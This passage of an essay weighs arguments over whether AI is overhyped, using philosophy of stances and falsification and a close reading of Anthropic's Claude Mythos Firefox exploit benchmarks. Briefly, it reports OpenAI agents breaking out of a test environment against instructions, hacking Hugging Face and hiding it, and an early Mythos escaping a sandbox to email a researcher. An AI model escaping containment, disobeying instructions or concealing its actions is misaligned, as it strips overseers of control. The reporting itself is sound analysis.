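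Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, go further and call the debate about what AI is or can do a "decoy". They say that while critics argue about the technology, investors and companies build networks of wealth and power that nobody is watching. They describe talk of an inevitable AI future as another decoy, and compare it to the second coming, a prophecy that can keep followers committed without coming true. Believers in this future treat a setback as a reason to spend more, because they think only a lack of resources stands in the way. Critics get drawn in as well. In 2023 many academics and civil society groups found they had to present their work as a contribution to AI, or as criticism of it, to win funding.

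But Vertesi and colleagues' history suggests that talk isn't enough. Before ChatGPT, they write, efforts to bring about crypto and the metaverse, a planned network of virtual worlds, had failed. The technology industry had plenty of money and access to the media then too. An obvious difference is that ChatGPT did something millions of people wanted. Belsunces Gonçalves accepts that visible progress made AGI more believable, and mentions a 2020 OpenAI paper on how models improve with size, which ChatGPT's success seemed to confirm. If AI attracted so much money partly because of what it could do, then explaining the investment by promises alone exaggerates the power of hype.

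### What changes if AI is as capable as promised

Some conclusions of the power view hold whether AI is weak or strong. Vertesi and colleagues describe how the largest technology companies are gaining control of energy, chips, computing and models all at once, and citizens may reasonably object to that even if the models are excellent. The objection is stronger if they are, because control over a technology that could do most intellectual work would matter far more than control over a mediocre chatbot. The complaint that the public has no say doesn't depend on quality either. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green also include rapid spread in what they call entrenchment, but the objection to rapid spread does depend on what the technology does. Few people would object to the rapid spread of a good vaccine, so a critic who counts the spread of AI as a harm needs evidence about its effects where it is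 used.

The charge that investors are wasting their money depends even more on the facts. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that AGI "is not technically feasible", and told Hendrix that AI cannot deliver the promised profit. But the paper also cites researchers who think language models already amount to AGI, so the point is disputed within the literature it surveys. It is also hard to prove that AGI is infeasible while maintaining that nobody has defined it.

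*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) has a similar weakness. It analysed the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, where participants suggested that AI would cure cancer and help stop climate change, and one put its cash value at $14 quadrillion or more. Industry representatives called the technology inevitable but also said that strict rules might stall it. The study criticises such visions for taking the place of evidence, which is fair however good AI turns out to be. But it also endorses Bender's view that the technology will never live up to the hype, and transcripts of hearings can't support that forecast.

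The argument that AI safety is a distraction also depends on the danger being small. Vertesi and colleagues treat safety as a decoy when the discussion leaves out who holds power, and Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls human extinction a "fantasy" that distracts from present damage. Phillips (2026), also writing from the left, responds in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that the dangers are real too. Phillips describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment, went online against explicit instructions, hacked the AI development platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done.

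In the interview, Hendrix asked how people who study hype keep up with real technical advances. Bareis replied that one should first ask what problem AI is meant to solve, and Arends asked at what human cost. These are good questions, but weighing a cost requires some idea of the benefit, which depends on what the systems can do.

The power view includes a stance, which is the advice to stop arguing about capabilities and watch the companies. But its claim that hype entrenches the industry is a position, because it is a claim about cause and effect. Supporters of the view disagree about this claim: Chowdhary, Zhang and Green say hype is a problem because it helps the industry gain power, whereas Blix and Glimmer say the problems would remain if the hype disappeared. Researchers could look for evidence by tracing particular decisions, such as a school district's purchase of a chatbot or a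 government's subsidy for a data centre, to see whether officials relied on promises about the future or on results they had already seen. They could also compare places where similar products were promoted to different degrees. If the companies gained as much power where there was little promotion, that would count against Chowdhary, Zhang and Green and in favour of Blix and Glimmer.

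## The view that calling AI "hype" is an attitude and not an argument

On December 2, 2026, twelve days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, the sports and culture site Defector published *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* The writer opens with the death of mathematics and remarks of the mathematician's announcement, "That doesn't mean anything. It could have been pre-IPO." The lines parody the opening of Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger*, and "pre-IPO" means before a company first sells shares to the public. A reader may suspect that Anthropic timed the proof to please investors, but the joke doesn't claim this, so nothing about the proof or the share sale could show the joke to be false.

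On the attitude view, many charges of hype, like that joke, express distrust and assert very little. Read writes in *The AI backlash backlash* that for many people AI became a symbol of "a wayward and over-powerful tech industry". Someone who sees AI this way can call a new model hype without knowing anything about it, because their real target is the industry. Anil Dash, a technologist whom Willison (2025) quotes, agreed with the substance of nearly every common criticism of AI but complained that critics were competing to phrase these criticisms most scathingly. Accuracy doesn't help much in that kind of competition.

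David Bachman, a mathematics professor who writes as profbachman, has not heard any administrator at his college tell staff to adopt AI or lose their jobs. Yet colleagues keep explaining why AI won't take their jobs, as if somebody had said it would. But his examples of this "AI hype hype" include two books for the general public, *AI Snake Oil*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, and *The AI Con*, and he accepts that people in business hear extravagant claims all the time. A warning that may be superfluous in a faculty meeting may still be useful to a hospital manager who gets a sales call every week.

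Expressing distrust can't be the whole meaning of the word, though. Someone can say "If this is hype, investors will lose money" without distrusting anything, and even while thinking it isn't hype. In the 1960s the philosopher Peter Geach raised the same difficulty for the view that calling an act wrong only expresses disapproval. "Hype" must therefore have some descriptive meaning too. The attitude view is more plausible as an account of what many speakers are doing when they use the word than as a definition of it.

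### Newton's two camps

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. The first, mostly outsiders who post on social media and in newsletters, thinks AI "is fake and sucks". The second, mostly researchers and people inside the companies, thinks it is real and dangerous. Newton sided with the second camp and thought the outsiders were comforting themselves with the idea that AI would soon disappear.

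Newton argued that AI was real by pointing out that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and that technology companies planned to spend $250 billion on infrastructure the following year. He also listed things people had done with AI in 2024, such as detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice. The spending is the weakest evidence, because the dispute is about whether the investors are right. The number of users is stronger evidence, at least against anyone who says that nobody wants the product.

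Newton also accused critics of "staring at the floor", meaning that they collected trivial failures while the best performance kept improving. GPT-4, for example, correctly answered all the prompts that Marcus had used to expose failures in two earlier models. Marcus replied that companies train new models on the examples he publishes, so the models answer those correctly but still fail on slight variations. This part of their disagreement was factual, because anyone could test Marcus's claim by writing new variations.

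Newton's own summary of the "fake and sucks" view also makes it look like a position. The view is roughly that language models only predict text and don't understand concepts as people do, that making them bigger brings diminishing returns, and that these limits are permanent, so the companies will probably never recover their investment. Some people may well believe this because it comforts them, but evidence could count against each of these claims.

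The critics replied that Newton had caricatured them. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus wrote that he had always expected AGI to arrive, just not soon, and expected language models to survive as one tool among many. He said that AI is real, and that language models are "wildly overrated" but already dangerous, since a model that gets facts wrong can still produce propaganda. He also suspected that some achievements on Newton's list came from specialised systems. This is a good objection, because Newton had told readers that by "AI" he meant generative AI and the language models behind it. Newton had conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but added that his arguments were useful to people who do, which holds Marcus responsible for a view he rejects.

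David Karpf, an academic who studies technology and politics, admitted in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that a search of his old posts would surely turn up some version of that phrase, probably written while he was laughing at a headline. But he objected to judging critics by their jokes when they had also written serious criticism. A critic can consistently think that a technology is both bad and dangerous. Karpf's example is ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire and tells the police where it came from. The New York Times discussed its possible effects on privacy in 2012, but didn't report until 2024 that an audit had found the system wasted officers' time. A product like this is dangerous because the police rely on it and it doesn't work.

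Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, counts at least nine kinds of sceptic in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024). They include cognitive scientists who doubt that bigger language models will reason as people do, linguists who use the models in their research, teachers, artists, and writers who like AI but think that predictions of doom are exaggerated. Marcus has his own category. For each of the other eight, Riley asks whether its members think AI is fake or sucks. He answers "no" for seven and "kind of" for the "neo-Luddite wing", which includes the journalist Ed Zitron. When Riley pressed Newton for names besides Marcus, Newton offered only Zitron and the website Pivot to AI, both from that wing. Riley belongs to the movement and sorted people by his own impressions, although Willison (2024), whom he listed, thought the description fitted.

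Riley's list is good evidence that Newton misdescribed the critics who publish essays and research. It is weaker evidence about the far larger number of people who write "hype" under a news story. Karpf's admission suggests that even careful critics sometimes use such phrases to jeer. The same person can defend a position in an essay and express an attitude in a post, so it makes more sense to classify remarks than the people who make them.

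### Explaining why the other side believes it

In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* (2025), the political scientist Yascha Mounk complains about three kinds of article: those that dismiss AI as incompetent, those that call it a "stochastic parrot" (a 2021 paper's phrase for a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them), and those that say its economic effects will be small. He gives reasons against all three. For example, he replies to the parrot argument that if chatbots do in moments what took skilled people weeks, the world will change however they do it. But he also calls attempts to deny the coming revolution "little more than cope", which explains away the critics' view without answering their arguments.

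In *The Rage of the AI Guy* (2025), the essayist Freddie deBoer made the same charge in reverse. He wrote that Mounk offers his certainty and frustration as proof, and that enthusiasts want AI to rescue them from commuting, student loans and eventually death. He compared them to the religious movements that have always expected the end of the world. The charge is a little unfair to Mounk, who did give reasons. DeBoer also guessed that Mounk left most of his own writing to chatbots and therefore resented people who avoid them. Mounk called this libellous, and deBoer added a note accepting his word that he did not use chatbots in this way. The guess would have been irrelevant even if correct, because someone who lets a chatbot write his essays could still be right about chatbots.

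Kumar, Themelis and colleagues (2026), including the philosopher Joshua May, give a more careful account of motives. They disagree with one another about AI and wrote their essay together partly to correct for their own biases. They argue that AI threatens the income and status of academics, writers and artists, who therefore accept whatever arguments against it they can find. Other writers get attention by supplying those arguments, and in some circles opposing AI is also a way to show solidarity. This could explain why able people accept weak arguments. Kumar and colleagues think the heads of AI companies fool themselves too, since they stand to gain a great deal if everyone believes their forecasts.

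They also say explicitly that pointing to people's motives doesn't refute them. Anyone who thinks otherwise commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin. So they examine the arguments. In reply to the complaint that each use of a chatbot damages the climate, they estimate that a year of heavy use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for everything an average American does. If those figures are right, the complaint is weak whoever makes it. They give more weight to a related worry about how fast data centres will grow. Critics have the same motive for raising both objections, so nobody can use the motive to judge which is better.

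The disagreement may also have a simpler explanation than motive, since both sides could be reasoning sensibly from different samples of AI's output. The newsletter essay *Nothing To See Here* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thinks that people without the time or curiosity to experiment see mostly junk content and answers to questions about roasting a turkey, while those who do experiment keep surprising themselves. This explanation fits one of Mounk's targets, the New Yorker writer Jia Tolentino, who wrote that she had never used ChatGPT. If it is right, an hour with a good model should change more minds than an accusation of denial, and researchers could test whether it does.

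### Stances that make sense

A stance can be reasonable even though it is neither true nor false. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen developed this idea in *The Empirical Stance* (2002) to solve a puzzle about empiricism, roughly the doctrine that experience is the only source of information about the world. If that doctrine is a factual belief, then by its own standard only experience could support it, but no experience could show that there are no other sources. An empiricist who holds it as an established fact therefore breaks the empiricist rule. Van Fraassen concludes that empiricism must be a stance. In his *Précis* of the book, he describes a stance as a cluster of attitudes that may include factual beliefs but consists especially of "intentions, commitments, and values".

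Teller (2004), in *What Is a Stance?*, thinks the argument proves less than this, because an empiricist could go on believing the doctrine without claiming that reason compels anyone to accept it. But Teller finds the notion of a stance useful and compares it to a policy, which can be well or badly chosen, can be overridden by other considerations, and can be argued about by appealing to facts as well as values. Teller imagines trainers who use only Labradors as guide dogs because assessing every dog of every breed would be impractical. The policy is sensible, but it doesn't imply that no poodle could do the job.

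"Don't believe an AI company's announcement until outsiders have checked it" is a policy of this kind. Whether it is wise depends partly on facts, since it would mostly cause delay if outside checks nearly always confirmed the announcements. But it gives no reason to say that a particular announcement is false. In the encryption scare, readers who followed it would have suspended judgement on December 1, when Walsh was already calling the whole affair a stunt.

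Karpf defends a more specific policy of being less forgiving of a wrong prediction the more power there was behind it. If a start-up founder with a slide deck promises to reform education within a decade, Karpf doesn't much care. If the US Department of Education is thinking of giving that founder billions of dollars, he pays close attention. This is reasonable because a powerful person's mistake harms more people. The policy helps critics choose which predictions to examine, but the power behind a prediction doesn't determine whether it is wrong. Karpf recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within five years. That prediction would have been just as wrong if someone with no influence had made it. By the same reasoning, critics deserve closer scrutiny once governments start to take their advice.

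### Claims that rule nothing out

The trouble starts when speakers mean to state a fact but protect it from every objection. In *Theology and Falsification* (1950), Antony Flew describes two explorers who find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One believes that a gardener tends it, and the other is sceptical. They keep watch but see nobody, so the believer suggests that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, and still find nobody. The believer now says that the gardener also has no scent and can't feel electric shocks. Finally the sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all. Flew argues that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so a statement that rules nothing out asserts nothing. The believer started with a real claim but qualified it until it ruled nothing out, which Flew calls death "by a thousand qualifications".

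"Language models can't reason" could go the same way if critics replied, each time a model solved a harder problem, that it hadn't *really* reasoned. DeBoer comes close to this. He defends the parrot argument by writing that "it doesn't matter what LLMs can do", because the phrase accurately describes how they work. That might be a claim about the mechanism, which research on the models' internals could support or undermine. But deBoer also says that ChatGPT lost at chess to a 1978 games console because it can't reason. If losing at chess is evidence that a model can't reason, solving a hard problem has to be some evidence that it can.

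Redefining a word isn't always an evasion. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, and they deny that AI has produced one. An AI proof that mathematicians could follow and learn from would refute their claim. But their definition does change the subject, because most people who doubted that AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis weren't thinking about insight. The Association for Human Mathematics set a stricter standard when it objected that no mathematician could confirm the proof "with full certainty". De Toffoli and Duede note that mathematicians' proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, so requiring full certainty would also exclude much of human mathematics.

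In the symposium *Theology & Falsification* (Flew, Hare and Mitchell, 1971), R. M. Hare and Basil Mitchell each answered Flew with a parable of his own. Hare imagined a man convinced that all Oxford dons want to murder him. His friends introduce him to the kindest dons they can find, and he puts the kindness down to cunning. By Flew's test the man asserts nothing, yet something has clearly gone wrong with his outlook, and it affects how he lives. Mitchell imagined a resistance fighter who meets a stranger, is deeply impressed, and resolves to trust him. Later the stranger sometimes helps the resistance and sometimes appears in police uniform, handing patriots over to the enemy. The fighter admits that this counts against the stranger but goes on trusting him.

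People who put every AI success down to fraud resemble Hare's man. Many critics are more like Mitchell's fighter, because they have a reason for their distrust, such as years of broken promises, and can admit that a result counts against their view without abandoning it. Mitchell thought nobody could say in advance how long this remains reasonable. It depends on how good the original reason was and on whether the believer takes the evidence against the belief seriously. A critic can therefore keep the view after one impressive result, but should count that result as evidence against it.

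### Three tests, with a critic and an enthusiast

These ideas suggest three questions for anyone who calls AI overhyped or, for that matter, underhyped:

- Which claim does the speaker say is false, or unwarranted by the evidence available when someone made it?
- What evidence would make the speaker withdraw the charge?
- When evidence of that kind appeared, did the speaker's view move?

Someone who can't answer may have a sensible stance but hasn't yet stated a position.

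An observation is good evidence for a claim only if a different result would have counted against it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky wrote that people had named the hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. That makes the warning more credible than an interpretation made afterwards. But miners also took a healthy canary as a sign that the air was safe, and Yudkowsky doesn't say in the remark whether he would have worried less if the hypothesis had stayed unproved.

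Marcus is a good critic to test because he has written so much. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt drew 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's newsletter posts of 2022 to 2026, so Marcus is clearly doing more than expressing distaste. His phrase "wildly overrated" is vague until he says whose rating he means, but he also disputes the definite claim that more data and computing power alone will turn language models into AGI.

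Marcus has also named evidence that would count against him. After Elon Musk said in 2022 that AGI might arrive before 2029, Marcus and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa offered in Fortune that June to bet him $500,000 that he was wrong. According to *Gary Marcus*, a page of excerpts from the blog Astral Codex Ten, Marcus listed five tasks, such as reading a novel and answering complicated questions about it, and would admit he was wrong if AI managed at least three in time. The bet would test his forecast about AGI but not his charge that language models are overrated, since they could fall short of AGI and still be better than their reputation.

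It is harder to say whether his view changes. The title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, suggests that it doesn't, but a commenter there found him willing to admit mistakes when nobody attacked him. In April 2026 he called the coding tool Claude Code "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM", according to YesPress' *Gary Marcus*. The Riemann proof amazed Marcus but left his general view unchanged, partly because Claude had relied on Lean. He had told Newton in 2024 that if generative AI improved, it would probably be because developers had added something besides data and computing power. Because he stated this qualification in advance, it is a prediction, unlike the qualifications that Flew's believer added after each failure. But it is very broad, since many AI products now combine a model with other software. Marcus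 would have a stronger position if he said which successes he would credit to the model.

Mounk, who thinks AI is "if anything, underhyped", also makes some definite claims, such as that chatbots rival "all but the most gifted humans" in most fields, which people could test field by field. He is much less clear about what would count against his comparison with the Industrial Revolution. He accepts that the promised productivity gains and upheaval in office work had not yet appeared, and attributes this to regulation, professionals who protect their jobs, and the time companies need to reorganise. If share prices collapse, his precedent is the internet, which transformed the economy after the crash of 2000. These explanations are plausible, but together they cover every economic disappointment he considers, and he gives no date by which the gains should arrive. DeBoer is clearer about what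 would count against his own view. He asks enthusiasts to show him changes as visible as those that cars and electric light brought, and has since offered a wager.

A single essay can't establish whether Mounk's view changes with the evidence, but his discussion of jobs gives a hint. He recalls that ten years earlier, the conventional wisdom was that automation would threaten truck drivers and other manual workers, and that chatbots then shifted the worry to office workers. He predicts that capable robots will arrive in the relatively near future and put manual jobs at risk too, rather than concluding that such forecasts are unreliable. Mounk may be right, and Marcus may be wrong about his own, more precise claims. But if the robots don't arrive soon, Mounk's readers will have no way to tell whether his prediction has failed or is only delayed.

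## What an argument that AI is overhyped has to establish

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on April 7, 2026. Two days later, Wiblin (2026), in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, told podcast listeners how good the model was at attacking the Firefox browser. By his account, Opus 4.6, the company's previous model, had a 1% success rate at turning a Firefox bug it had found into a serious attack, and Mythos had a 72% success rate. This was one of the claims at issue in the Effective Altruism Forum dispute. To show that it was hype, a critic has to answer five questions:

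1. Who made the claim, and to whom?
2. Which system and which ability was it about, and as of what date?
3. How good did the speaker say the system was?
4. How good is it really, or how good did the evidence at the time show it to be?
5. Is the difference large enough to matter to the audience?

Someone who says AI is underhyped, or that a critic has underclaimed, has to answer the same questions, but must show that the claims are too weak rather than too strong.

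### What the Firefox test measured

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had already published the counts for security specialists in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Mythos had produced 181 working exploits, meaning programs that use a bug to make software do what an attacker wants, and Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Wiblin's listeners heard only "the browser Firefox", but the paper mentioned that the exploits were for a JavaScript "shell". From that, a specialist could tell that the models had attacked one component of Firefox and not the whole browser.

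Anthropic described the test in the technical report it released with the model. The researchers gave each model fifty categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed the underlying bugs in the next version. The models attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, in a test environment that lacked the real browser's sandbox (a barrier between that code and the rest of the computer) and several other defences. Each model made five attempts from each category, 250 in all. A model received a full mark for taking complete control of the program and half a mark for partial control.

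Wiblin had the numbers right: Mythos fully succeeded in 72.4% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%. But Anthropic found that almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs. A model could start from one category and switch to a more promising bug elsewhere in the set, and Mythos kept choosing those two. The 72% is therefore the share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of bugs that Mythos could exploit. Mythos has a much smaller lead when counted by bugs, since it used four and Opus 4.6 used one.

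Anthropic then repeated the test without those two bugs. *Firefox 147*, a web page about the test, lists the scores from the company's charts:

| Model | Full success, all bugs | Full success, two bugs removed | Full or partial success, all bugs | Full or partial success, two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | about 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
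| Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |

This is enough to show that Wiblin's sentence was misleading. A listener would naturally take it to mean that Mythos could exploit about seven in ten Firefox bugs in the browser as people use it. The test supports neither that rate for Firefox bugs in general nor the claim that the exploits would work in ordinary use. Removing two bugs cut the success rate by a factor of sixteen, so the original rate is very weak evidence of how Mythos would do on a typical bug. Anthropic explained all this in the report Wiblin was summarising, so the evidence was available when he spoke.

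The 4.4% is just as easy to misuse. Wiblin's critic on the forum quoted it without Opus 4.6's score in the same rerun. A harder test should lower every model's score, so the figure alone doesn't show whether Mythos had lost its lead. Opus 4.6 scored about zero. If it had also scored 4.4%, Mythos's whole advantage would have depended on two bugs. Mythos's lead in full successes shrank from about 72 percentage points to about four, while its lead in full and partial successes combined grew from 69 points to 78. Attackers usually want full control, so the shrinking lead probably matters more, but the rerun doesn't show that the two models were equally good.

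Both the 72% and the 4.4% success rates are relevant to how dangerous Mythos is. The 72% is roughly how reliably it exploits an easy bug when there is one to find, which matters because attackers look for easy bugs. The 4.4% is how often it succeeds after somebody has fixed the easiest ones, which is more relevant to well-maintained software.

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a blog post from the following week, makes several fair criticisms of the test: the target was not the full browser, another model had found the bugs, and Mozilla had already fixed them. It then concludes that without the two bugs Mythos is "NOT distinguishable" from Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model. The percentages correspond to 11 full successes for Mythos and 2 for Sonnet 4.6, out of 250 each. If the models were equally good and the attempts independent, a difference at least that large would turn up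 by chance about one time in fifty. The attempts weren't really independent, since they all drew on the same small set of bugs, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. But Mythos achieved at least partial control in 213 attempts and Sonnet 4.6 in 30. Chance doesn't explain that. The critic had overstated the case against Mythos by leaving out half of the chart, much as Wiblin had overstated the case for it by leaving out the test conditions.

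*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence in May, with results from two wider tests. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, but university researchers led the development of both tests. One uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos took full control with 21 of them, and no other model did so with any of them when using the same supporting software. The other test covers 898 known flaws in many different programs, and its main comparison had some standard defences switched off. Within two hours per task, Mythos exploited 157 of the intended flaws (about 17%) and Opus 4.6 exploited 15 (about 2%). So Mythos was far ahead of Opus 4.6, as listeners might have gathered from the podcast, but they would have been wrong to conclude that it could exploit most bugs.

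The model version and the date also matter. Anthropic ran the original Firefox test on newer models for a report in July 2026. Opus 4.8 fully succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, Opus 5 in 52.4% and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. A critic who said that summer that "Claude Opus" could exploit Firefox bugs about 1% of the time would have been quoting a real result from an older model, but the newest Opus model succeeded more than fifty times as often.

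Whether the gap in Wiblin's claim mattered depends on what a listener was going to use the claim for. The test had left out Firefox's main defences, which mattered a great deal to someone deciding whether the browser was still safe to use. A software company deciding whether to fix its bugs faster could have ignored the difference between 72% and 17%, because either figure is a good reason to hurry. The stakes also affect how much evidence a speaker needs before making the claim.

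### Two gaps and four cases

For the fourth question, a critic can compare what the speaker asserted either with what the system can do or with what the evidence supported at the time. The first comparison shows whether the claim was false, and the second shows whether it was unwarranted. A claim can be false even if good evidence supported it, and an unwarranted claim can turn out to be true.

| | True | False |
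|---|---|---|
| **Warranted when made** | "Mythos gets further than Opus 4.6 with the same Firefox bugs" (April 2026) | "Mythos can't complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment" (April 2026) |
| **Unwarranted when made** | "AI will help to prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026" (if someone had said it in 2022) | Jensen Huang's claim that self-driving cars were possible "right now" (2017) |

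The industrial example comes from the reports on Mythos. In April, outside testers found that an early version failed a simulated attack on the kind of computer system that runs physical machinery. In July, Anthropic published findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, that Mythos had completed a simulation of this kind in three of ten attempts. Concluding from the April result that the model couldn't do it would have been wrong, but not unreasonable.

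flyingpenguin went further in April and wrote that Mythos "cannot operate against OT", short for operational technology, which is the general name for such systems. The evidence didn't support a statement that broad even then. On the same page as the failed attempt, Anthropic had warned that the results were a lower bound, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

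The Riemann example shows that a claim can be hype and still turn out to be true. In 2022 language models still made mistakes in school arithmetic, and anyone who promised that one would help prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics within four years would have had almost no evidence. The promise would have come true, because Levent Alpöge proved the conjecture with Claude's help in November 2026 and computer checks confirmed the proof. On Intemann's definition, which concerns what the evidence so far supports, it would still have been hype if it encouraged people to rely on it. A critic who objected in 2022 would have been right to object and wouldn't have to take it back now, but would have been mistaken to conclude that AI was not going to prove the hypothesis. Poor evidence for a claim is a reason to trust the speaker less, and perhaps a reason not to spend money based on the claim,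 but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

Defenders can make the opposite mistake by treating a later success as proof that an earlier promise was reasonable. If investors had backed every technology whose promoter spoke as confidently as Huang did in 2017, they would have lost most of their money.

The two comparisons also take different amounts of time. Wiblin also claimed that Mythos, given the tools that would make it useful, "could probably break out of whatever software box we try to put it in". He told listeners that this was his own common-sense interpretation and that Anthropic didn't say it directly. There was some evidence for it, since an early version had escaped from one test environment and emailed a researcher. But Anthropic reported in the same document that, in a harder test, Mythos failed to find any new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.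 A critic could therefore say on the day of the podcast that "whatever software box" went beyond the evidence. It is much harder to tell whether the claim was true, because it covers boxes that nobody had tried, so a critic who says it was *false* has to wait for more tests.

It helps if people who call a claim hype say whether they mean that it hasn't been shown yet or that it is false. The first charge is often easy to prove but implies little, while the second is a claim about the technology and needs its own evidence.

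### Ability now, ability later, usefulness and money

In a few sentences, Wiblin went from test scores to Anthropic's future revenue. He said Mythos had advanced about twice as far as past trends predicted. He took the recent jump in Anthropic's revenue as a "pretty good proxy" for how much more useful Opus 4.6 had become. If usefulness kept rising with ability, he argued, Mythos would have a larger economic impact than anything before it, and the company's revenue would probably reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

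A critic who calls AI overhyped has to say which of four linked things is overstated: what a system can do now, what it or its successors will be able to do, how useful it is to people, or how much money someone will make from it. Any one of them can be overstated while the others aren't.

The Firefox test was about *present ability*. Anthropic found that its measure of overall ability bent upwards with Mythos, but the size of the bend varied significantly when its researchers changed the data or the method. The results therefore supported "faster than the trend" better than "twice as far".

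Claims about *future ability* need a different kind of argument, because no test of an existing model can settle them. A forecaster has to show a trend and give a reason to think it will continue, and a critic who expects it to stop has to give a reason too. Dreyfus was right that the chess programs of the 1960s were bad, but people could infer very little from this about the programs of the 1990s.

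*Usefulness* depends on the work around the system as well as on the system itself. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's staff reported that they were about four times as productive with Mythos as without AI, but the company expected this to speed up its research by much less than a factor of two, because other parts of the work would hold it up. Both figures could be accurate, but a headline that used only the first would exaggerate the effect on research. *Beyond the AI hype*, a 2025 guide for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of GPT-4, which scored very well on a bar exam. Lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, so even an accurate score wouldn't show that the model could do a lawyer's job.

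A system can also be more useful than a test suggests. Mozilla credited Mythos with helping to find 271 security bugs in a new version of Firefox before its release, compared with 22 that Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two models examined different versions. Mozilla's chief technology officer for Firefox also didn't go into how serious the 271 bugs were. But the model helped Mozilla protect real software, whatever its success rate at writing exploits.

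*Financial value* is the furthest from the technology. The Centre for Future Generations noted that investors valued OpenAI at about 46 times its revenue, compared with the usual 12 or so for software companies. It pointed out that a high ratio may mean that a company is overvalued or that investors expect its sales to grow a lot. The same guide reports that the price of using OpenAI's models fell by 99% in 18 months, so the company had to sell a hundred times as much to earn the same revenue. A technology can therefore be as useful as its promoters say and still be a poor investment, if competition passes most of the benefit on to buyers. A crash in AI shares would be good evidence that investors had paid too much, but weak evidence about what the models can do.

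Broad attacks on AI and broad defences of it often treat these claims as one. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of Bender and Hanna's book, sums up their thesis as the view that AI is massively overhyped and "a mostly useless technology". Those are separate charges, since people can exaggerate what a useful product does or describe a useless one accurately. The summary is also harsher than the book, in which Bender and Hanna accept that some well-tested tools work. The review makes a stronger objection when it says that their picture of AI is outdated, though it would have been accurate enough for the systems of 2020. A reader can easily check this by listing the abilities that Bender and Hanna say AI lacks and seeing whether systems had them when the book came out in 2025.

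### From single claims to "AI is overhyped"

Even if a critic answered all five questions about Wiblin's Firefox figure, Epic's sepsis tool and Huang's self-driving cars, and found that each was hype, this would tell us little about the many thousands of other claims people make about AI every year. The critic chose those three because they were bad. A defender could choose three claims that sounded extravagant and came true, and that list would tell us little about the rest either.

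To conclude that AI is overhyped in general, a critic needs a fair sample of claims, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. The analysis of Gary Marcus's newsletter posts did something like this, but it covered only one writer. A fair sample of claims about "AI" is much harder to define.

Bender argues that the term "AI" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. If that is right, there is no natural list of systems to sample from, which is a problem for critics as well as promoters, because "AI is overhyped" uses the same term. A researcher could still collect whatever people say under the name "AI", just as one can survey horoscopes without thinking that astrology has a real subject matter. But they would have to choose where to look. Company announcements, newspapers, research papers, social media and sales calls would probably give very different answers,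 and outsiders rarely hear sales calls.

deBoer looks at the press. He complains that the "maximalist position" has won the news cycle, that arguments for human extinction or utopia are "a dime a dozen", and that the New York Times ran a magazine issue on AI without a line of real scepticism. He may well be right about the coverage. But an essayist's impression of the news isn't a sample, since a wild article is easier to remember than a dull and accurate one. He is also describing how common and how dramatic the claims are. To get from there to exaggeration, one still has to compare them with the evidence.

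Someone arguing that AI is overhyped also has to choose how to weigh claims. Suppose that of a hundred claims about AI, eighty are accurate and reach ten thousand people each, while twenty are badly exaggerated and reach a million each. Then 80% of the claims are accurate, but about 96% of the times someone hears a claim, it is an exaggerated one. A defender could honestly report the first figure and a critic the second. Which way of counting is better depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether to trust researchers should probably count claims, and someone who wants to know whether the public has been misled should count listeners. A regulator might prefer to count the money people spent as a result.

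Claims that understate what AI can do make the weighing even harder. If a school buys a chatbot that can't teach, and a bank ignores a warning about hacking because an expert called it hype, the two mistakes don't cancel out. Public opinion of AI might be roughly right on average while both the school and the bank were badly wrong, and a single verdict such as "overhyped" or "underhyped" hides this.

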